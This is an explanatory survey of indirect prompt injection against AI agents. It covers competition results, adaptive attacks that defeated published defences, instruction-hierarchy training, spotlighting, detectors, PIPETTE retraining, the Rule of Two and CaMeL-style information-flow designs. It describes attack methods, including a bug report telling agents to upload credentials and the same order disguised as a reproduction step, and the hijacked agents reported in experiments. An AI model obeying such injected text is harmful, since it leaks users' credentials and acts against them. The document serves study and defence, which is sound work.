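A competition in which several hundred people write attacks gives a better idea of what determined humans can find than a test in which researchers write them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several of the companies whose models it tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025.

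Each participant wrote text for one marked place in a prepared transcript, such as the body of an email the agent had just opened. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely know this much, but the participants' attacks had to work in a single turn.

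Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 2.5% in coding scenarios and 4.8% against agents using other tools. The organisers switched off extended reasoning on ten of the models to make the comparison fairer. The most successful of 27 strategies, imitating the model's reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, far below the rates that Ye and colleagues measured for carefully forged reasoning.

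These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try a text, read the agent's response and submit the text for judging only if the attack looked promising. The 8,648 successes across all 13 models were 3.2% of the texts tried but 12.8% of those submitted.

Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the autumn, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

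This is real progress, but old attacks are an easier test for a model than new ones. Gray Swan shares successful attacks with the developers of the models they broke, and a developer may train later models on something similar. Rates from different rounds also can't be compared directly, because the organisers write new scenarios each time. Reflection says Beam is taking part in a three-week public contest in which people attack agents running with the software that surrounds them in real use. The results should be closer to the risk that users face.

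### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. It fails with probability $1-p$, and if the attempts are independent, $n$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$).

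| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be far off. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 of the 37 scenarios (80%), but participants succeeded in 13.

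Part of the gap probably comes from uneven effort, since participants chose which scenarios to attack. But scenarios also differ in difficulty, and a failure is a sign that the attacker may have picked a hard one. If attempts succeeded 1% of the time on every target, a hundred attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. If they instead succeeded 2% of the time on half of all targets and never on the rest, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of success on a randomly chosen target would be 43% after a hundred attempts, and more attempts could never raise it above 50%.

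Sending the same text again adds even less if the model tends to respond the same way each time, as the models did in Isbarov and colleagues' live pipelines. The same applies when an attacker sends one text to a hundred projects that use the same agent. Most of the agents will probably respond as the first few do, whether they ignore the text or obey it, so an attacker who succeeds with those few may hijack nearly all of them.

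An attacker's chances can be higher than the formula predicts. If the attacker learns from each failure, $p$ rises with each attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, so someone who has found a working attack has odds much better than one in a hundred. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a single discovery can be useful against many targets.

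Many teams in the LLMail-Inject contest needed hundreds of attempts. An attacker who needs that many can make them in private, which may be one reason the public record contains so few repeated attempts. In the census, no repository received more than four hidden attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, directly measured how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Their attacker is a group of AI agents that try injections, see how close each one came to working, and share what they learn. The test has 100 scenarios, and the attacker succeeds in a scenario if it finds any injection that works. The result is therefore a success rate for a whole campaign and isn't comparable with the per-attempt rates from the competition.

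In each scenario, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording somebody's vital signs while booking a tutoring session. A model might refuse to send out a password because it recognises the danger, but to refuse a harmless action, it has to recognise that the instruction came from a tool's output. Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker could combine several harmless actions into a harmful one.

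The strongest version of this attacker succeeded against even the most robust models, and every model was easier to hijack when the attacking agents were more capable. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, were remarkably easy to hijack. The researchers tested four Gemini versions with Google's protections outside the model switched off, so those results apply to the models alone. A complete product might have stopped some of the attacks.

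### Why attacks found in the wild do worse than designed ones

The census rate of one in 3.3 million measures how often people hide attacks on GitHub, so it is compatible with any success rate. It is harder to explain why most current models ignored all 43 real attacks when two thirds of the attacks in a designed test succeeded.

| Test | What the text or file tried to do | Models | What counted as success |
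|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by Nakibly and Babo | Mostly steal secrets, get side jobs done or forge verdicts | GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 | The requested action in one response |
| Singh and colleagues | Mostly get actions that resemble development work | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The unsafe action during a full run |
| Zhu and colleagues | Run malicious code during setup or tests | Mainly GPT-5.4 | A secret reaching an outside server |
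| Dziemian and colleagues | Cause a harmful action related to the agent's task | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | The action, usually with no sign of it in the reply |

Concealment is an unlikely explanation, because Singh and colleagues also hid attacks in HTML comments, and these worked about as well as visible ones. The request itself probably matters more. Many of the real attackers claimed special authority and asked for something unrelated to the issue, which looks more suspicious than a bug report that calls for a new package.

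The way the attacks were selected may widen the gap. The census found only hidden attacks, which did not have to convince a maintainer. Researchers who build a test have the time and incentive to make their attacks convincing.

The replay also used newer models, which their makers may have trained to resist these attacks. Nobody has run both sets of attacks on the same models, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from worse attacks. The experiment would be simple because Nakibly and Babo have published their attacks. Anyone could try them on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 over full runs, then try the package requests on the newer models. If the newer models still installed the package, their good record against the 43 real attacks would be weak evidence that they could resist an attacker who wrote a better issue.

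## Training and filtering against injected instructions

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in outside text, mark that text so the model recognises it, or have a separate detector check the text first. All three methods depend on a model judging text correctly, so an attacker can look for wording that it misjudges.

| Defence | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Training conversations in which roles agree or conflict | The developer rewards the model for following the higher-ranked role | A model that should ignore commands in tool output |
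| Spotlighting | An outside text, such as an issue | Software marks or encodes the text, and the system prompt explains how | The same text in a form the agent can recognise as foreign |
| Detector | An outside text, sometimes with the agent's answer | A separate model estimates whether it contains an injection | The text unchanged, flagged or removed |

### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages and both above tool output. A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless, so they divided these instructions into "aligned" ones, which serve the same goal as the higher-ranked instructions, and "misaligned" ones, which oppose that goal or are unrelated to it.

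"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that agree with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into parts placed at different ranks, and the model was trained to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web pages, another language model wrote injections into search results, and the model was trained to give the same answer as it would without them.

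This raised resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. For this version, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. That rule is too strict for the calendar bug, where the agent needs the reporter's steps.

A successor from OpenAI, described by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, states the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. If $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ contains the responses that the higher-ranked roles allow, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ those that role $i$ would accept, then

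$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule would allow an agent to add the stranger's poem to the README, because it can write the poem and still fix the bug. Many injections likewise request something extra without contradicting the user. The older definition works better here because it counts unrelated requests, such as the poem, as misaligned.

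In training, an attacking model tried messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them after each failure. A short program checked whether each response had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, for example to keep a PIN secret. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't score well by refusing everything. Without these requests, the average score on tests of unnecessary refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

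Training raised the model's resistance to OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections from 44% to 100%, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test. The trained model did worse when attackers could adapt. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers. The tasks were like the one with the PIN, so these rates don't apply directly to email or coding agents. An attacking model trained against the finished version also became steadily more successful.

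A ranking of roles is also too coarse to separate the user's manager from a stranger, because an email agent receives messages from both as the same kind of tool output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five fixed ranks and that it is unclear whether they can handle many more. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and gives more weight to violations near the top of the hierarchy.

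Extra levels help only if the software assigns them correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this training makes correct labels a security requirement, because the model gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. In the Copilot backdoor demonstration, the stranger's issue apparently arrived as a user message, so better hierarchy training might have helped the attacker.

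Ordinary training may also work against the hierarchy. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that models learn to trust tools because search results and program output are usually right, often more often than the user is. A coding agent should rely on a test result without following a command printed beside it, but a single rank for all tool output doesn't distinguish between the two.

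### Marking outside text

Developers usually can't retrain a supplier's model, but they can change outside text before the model reads it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the calendar issue might begin "Events^on^29^February^vanish". Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. In each case the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

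Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a particular keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting cut the attack's success rate by about half, from around 60%, while datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also did its ordinary tasks much worse on encoded text, so the researchers recommend encoding only for stronger models. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can write them too.

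They also warn that datamarking may not suit code. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program, so a coding agent would have to restore them correctly before editing anything.

Marking is meant to show the model where text came from, but it may work more by garbling the attacker's phrases. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that inserting a marker after every eight characters of an email worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. If so, an attacker could search for wording that still works with the markers inserted.

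### A bug report passes through a detector

Suppose the calendar developer puts a detector between GitHub and the coding agent. The detector is a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and the software removes anything above 0.5. (The scores below are invented.)

A stranger reports a bug and adds an instruction for any AI reading the issue to upload the project's settings file. The detector scores the issue 0.97 for likely injection, so the software withholds the whole issue from the agent. This protects the credentials in the settings file, but the agent also loses the description of the bug. Removing only the instruction would preserve the description, but the system would have to locate the instruction correctly.

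The stranger then rewrites the order as a step for reproducing the bug, claiming that the bug appears only after a test service has received the settings file. The new version scores 0.2 and reaches the agent. If the agent follows the step, the stranger gets the credentials in the file and may be able to publish an altered version of the program.

An honest user reports a bug and writes that whoever fixes it should ignore the earlier error message and run the tests with the clock set to 29 February. The report scores 0.8 because "ignore the earlier" sounds like an attack. The software removes the report, so the developer may not learn about the bug until it appears again on the next 29 February.

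Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and removes more honest reports. Let $p$ be the probability that a text contains an attack that would work, $M$ the cost of missing it and $F$ the cost of losing an honest report. Removing the text is the better choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If losing a legitimate report wastes an hour of work and a stolen credential wastes a thousand hours, the developer should remove any text with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a successful attack. Nearly everything removed could then be legitimate. The developer would do better to send borderline cases to a person, if there are few enough to read properly.

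*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a detector discards a whole tool result. With a detector called PromptGuard in front of a small model, one attack succeeded only 0.24% of the time. But the agent finished the user's task in 16.2% of those runs, compared with 31.9% with no defence.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A detector that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who can keep rewriting them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against such attackers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected that those evaluations used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

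Their main automated attack on agents was a search in which one language model proposed injections and another scored how close each came to working on the defended agent. The best attempts guided the next proposals, with up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test set of office and travel tasks. For other defences, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

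The table shows the search results for two models. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
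| Protect AI (detector) | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (second run) | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. The search got past MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

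The other five defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to prefer answers that serve the user over hijacked ones. Its reported attack success rate was 2%, but the search reached 96%. StruQ, another trained defence, failed in every test. So did Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word. It had been reported to miss almost no attacks. Attacks succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases against RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop users from extracting forbidden information.

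A fixed test can miss a model's vulnerability. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. This is below the success rate of more than 90% that the paper reports for most defences. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would close the gap, but they didn't test this.

The paper describes the spotlighting defence as using delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had already advised against. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the datamarking and encoding versions.

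The attackers had some unusual advantages, such as seeing a detector's confidence score after each attempt. But the contestants did better than the search with less information. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence could still make people succeed less often. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. But on a different task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting.

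The table's second column shows how the defences affect ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking. With PIGuard or Protect AI, Gemini completed only about half as many of these tasks as it did without them. However, He and colleagues found that a smaller model completed slightly more of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with PIGuard than without it. The two papers may have set up the detector differently, so anyone planning to use a detector should measure its false alarms on their own issues or email.

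### More attacks and weaker protection

Better training might still succeed where Meta-SecAlign and StruQ failed. Nasr and colleagues think both failed because they trained on attacks prepared in advance. They note that in image recognition, only training against freshly optimised attacks has worked. Suppliers now often retrain a model on injections that an automated attacker has found, as OpenAI did with Atlas. Intuitively, training on more successful attacks should make a model safer.

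*PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, tests that assumption. Two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were run against two small models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith collected a larger number of successful attacks on both models. The researchers then retrained each model on each program's collection of successful attacks in two ways, by having it imitate correct actions (SFT) or by rewarding good outcomes (RL). They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that the models had not met in training. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for the researchers' own collection.

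| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, RL | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, SFT | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four tests, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and on Llama-8B the collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671). The evidence that a larger collection can protect less comes mostly from the first row, where PISmith had 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. Even the difference in that row, 19 against 11, is not quite enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks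 because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the attack success rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

The researchers' explanation is that once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both programs had checks meant to encourage variety, but these compared wording, so a program could pass them by rephrasing the same trick. The retrained model then learned to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks. PIPETTE's own collection of attacks was the largest and protected best, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

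To get that variety, PIPETTE has a language model describe how each successful attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. It turns the descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $X$, and looks for a small set of basic techniques $D$ that can be combined to reproduce them:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}.$$

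The first term measures how badly the combinations fit. $\Gamma$ records how much of each technique an attack uses, and the second term penalises using many at once. A language model then grades how fully the known techniques explain each new attack, which gives a score $\text{ES}$ between 0 and 1. The attack program earns an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \cdot (1 - \text{ES}),$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A reworded old trick has an $\text{ES}$ near 1 and earns almost nothing.

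PIPETTE also changes the retraining. Before each action, the agent learns to check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. Nakash and colleagues found that merely asking an agent to reflect made little difference, but here the model is rewarded for doing it well. The researchers also score each word-sized token of the agent's output $y_j$ by comparing its probability under two temporary instructions, one to ignore the injection ($z^+$) and one to obey it ($z^-$):

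$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid H', z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid H', z^-, y_{<j})}.$$

Here $H'$ is the context containing the injection, and $y_{<j}$ is the output so far. A positive score means the token fits an agent that is still working for the user. Scoring each token shows the model which part of a long run went wrong, whereas a single score for the whole run can teach it to give up whenever a text looks suspicious.

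After the full training, fixed attacks on AgentDojo worked less than 0.5% of the time on both small models, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks (65.0%, up from 61.9%). The researchers then ran adaptive searches of about 250 attempts per task on three models. The stronger search gave these results.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
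| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Already has OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | 10.0% |

The remaining 10% on GPT-OSS-20B is 4 of the 40 tasks. Qwen3.6-27B also finished fewer of the users' tasks under this attack, 90.0% instead of 97.5%.

These rates are encouraging but probably overstate how well the defence works. The tests used the search that Nasr and colleagues developed, but a model of 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This weaker attacker hijacked even the undefended Llama-8B in only 17.5% of tasks, while the original search succeeded every time on the undefended Llama 3.3 70B. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 12.5% here and 96% with the original search, although the models and tasks also differed. PIPETTE's attackers were not told how the defence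 worked, and having such information had made a difference in attacks on MELON. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might succeed more often, that nobody has checked their grader against human judgement, and that narrow collections may not be the only cause of weak protection.

### Whether training can solve the problem

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubted in December 2025 that training could fully separate instructions from data. On this view, developers should expect some injections to succeed and plan for the damage. OpenAI expressed similar doubts that month, and *AutoPI*, a November 2026 paper on automated attacks, also assumes that prompt injection is unlikely to be eliminated.

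In more recent research, developers are hopeful about progress but don't claim a solution. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI see promise in training attacker and defender together with much more computing power. But in autumn 2026, Google DeepMind's persistent attacker still beat even the most robust models. Both positions can be right, since training has made attacks harder but determined attackers have so far still succeeded.

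Other researchers hope to separate the sources more clearly inside the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says that a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request, and looks for a way to correct this while the model runs. Wallace and colleagues suggested giving each role its own embedding, and Guo and colleagues cite a later method that does this. A model normally turns each token $x_i$ into a list of numbers $e(x_i)$. The method adds a second list that depends on the token's role:

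$$h_i = e(x_i) + s_{\text{role}(i)}.$$

Every word of an issue would then carry a mark that the surrounding software controls and a stranger can't type. This is clearly better than a label at the start of the text, which a model can overlook if the style suggests a different role. But the model's later layers combine information from all the tokens, and the model would still have to learn to act on the marks. The obvious next test is to run Nasr and colleagues' search against a model built this way.

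A perfect record of sources would probably have stopped the resignation letter, but it would have done little against the README in 0DIN's demonstration, because those setup steps came from the project itself.

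## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some injections will probably get past any training or filter, so developers also need to limit what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI advises companies that permission and policy controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. For example, if the calendar project's issue-sorting agent has a token that can't change code, GitHub will reject any code change the agent attempts, however convincing the stranger's issue was.

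Such limits are hard to choose because attackers often misuse permissions that the agent needs for its job.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and notes that suppliers have usually fixed reported leaks by blocking the route used to send data out.

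Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file.

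Both rules flag the calendar project's issue-sorting agent, which reads strangers' issues and posts comments. Although the repository is public, the agent's machine holds private data, including a GitHub token and a paid API key for the model. The developer could keep both credentials in a separate process that the agent can't inspect, or could have the agent choose a label from a fixed list instead of writing comments. If limited to labels, a hijacked agent could still mislabel an issue, but it would have no easy way to post a token.

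An email agent is harder to fix. Meta gives three options: the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, it works without sensitive data, or it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that ignores strangers is much less useful, and a worm like Morris II would arrive from a trusted correspondent anyway. An agent without access to a real inbox is also of little use. That leaves restrictions on sending, which have to cover every way data can leave. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a May 2026 attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such a message, it could load outside images, and the requests for those images could carry stolen links to the user's files.

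Some attacks can still work on an agent that follows one rule or both:

| Attack | On an agent without the full trifecta | On an agent that satisfies the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a stolen token | Fails | Fails |
| Sending a resignation letter | Works if the agent can send mail but has no private data | Works only if the developer didn't count the mail account as a sensitive system |
| Planting a backdoor in a public project | Works | Works only if the developer didn't count the repository as a sensitive system |
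| Writing a misleading summary or review | Works | Works |

A coding agent with no private data avoids the trifecta but can still write a backdoor, since the Trail of Bits attack did not require the agent to leak a secret while it was working. How the Rule of Two applies depends largely on what the developer considers sensitive. Code that thousands of people will run probably should count, even if anyone can read it. The agent would then have all three properties and need supervision, but Trail of Bits designed its attack to pass a maintainer's review.

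Meta says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. But a false answer can be serious if a maintainer relies on it to decide whether code is safe. The rule also applies to one session at a time, and Meta treats a fresh context as a new session, so an agent that saves notes could carry a stranger's text from a session with few permissions into one with many.

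### CaMeL plans before it reads

A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to Julie.

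1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the privileged model never sees what they contain.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
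4. The interpreter keeps labels on each value that record where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, a policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

If the notes contain an instruction to forward them to an outside address, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce text, and the program has no step that sends a second email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan that comes from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't add one.

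An attacker can still corrupt the values the plan uses. If the program looks up Julie's address in the notes, an injection could supply a different one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what the labels are meant to catch. Checking the labels resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the result depends on whose authority is behind each value. But the labels can't show whether the summary is accurate.

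### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL stopped every attack in two separate runs on AgentDojo but completed less than a third of the ordinary tasks. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defense, the agent completed 61.9% of tasks and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 30.9% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues allowed the planner 3 attempts instead of the usual 10, and they say that the original paper reports about 35% of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports the other run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which keeps the usual loop of tool calls, completed 59.

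*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with these results. The loss in performance may depend on the model, since the privileged model has to write a working program without seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version of CaMeL reduced performance less with more capable models.

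CaMeL's policy checks provide much of its protection, but they also account for much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports runs of CaMeL with the checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5, presumably by corrupting values, since CaMeL's design should have kept the plan itself intact. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

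In two other runs without policy checks, an injection did take control of the plan. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. To comply, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any of its tools, with the file's contents determining which. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was similar and involved a payment described in a document. CaMeL's designers considered it outside the threats they were defending against. Such a defence can keep an attacker from taking over the user's authority, but it can't help when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document the attacker wrote.

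The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL without policy checks. The user asked for a summary to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an injected instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the injected instruction as part of its user's request and sent the email.

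The Discord bot that filed players' requests under its own account hid where the text came from in much the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with their method. CaMeL on each agent already stopped nearly all the attacks in that test, so the Slack example mainly shows that this setup doesn't guarantee protection.

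### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels come from a wider field called information-flow control, in which software tracks how data moves through a program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how this can work for agents. In one version, each value has a label $(i, R)$. Here $i$ is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and $R$ is the set of people who may read the value. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the stricter label:

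$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2),$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is U if either value is untrusted. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carol may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

Two policies then cover many attacks. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the choice of tool and its arguments depended solely on trusted data. The second allows the agent to send a value only to people in $R$. Ordinary software enforces both policies, so injected instructions can't override them.

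The first policy blocks too much when applied to an ordinary agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager. Once the agent reads an outsider's email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and it can no longer send anything, including the summary. Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES that avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does. But FIDES hides a result only when showing it would worsen the context's label, so the model can still read trusted data directly. FIDES also chooses its actions one at a time instead of writing the full program first. A policy can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

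Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text. FIDES can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no. The label also records this form. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an important action because it carries only one bit of information. A free-text answer could contain a new injection, so the policy would block it.

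With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Under enforced policies, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Such policies block a basic planner soon after it reads anything untrusted. With the checks off, FIDES performed 6.3% worse than the basic planner because of its extra machinery.

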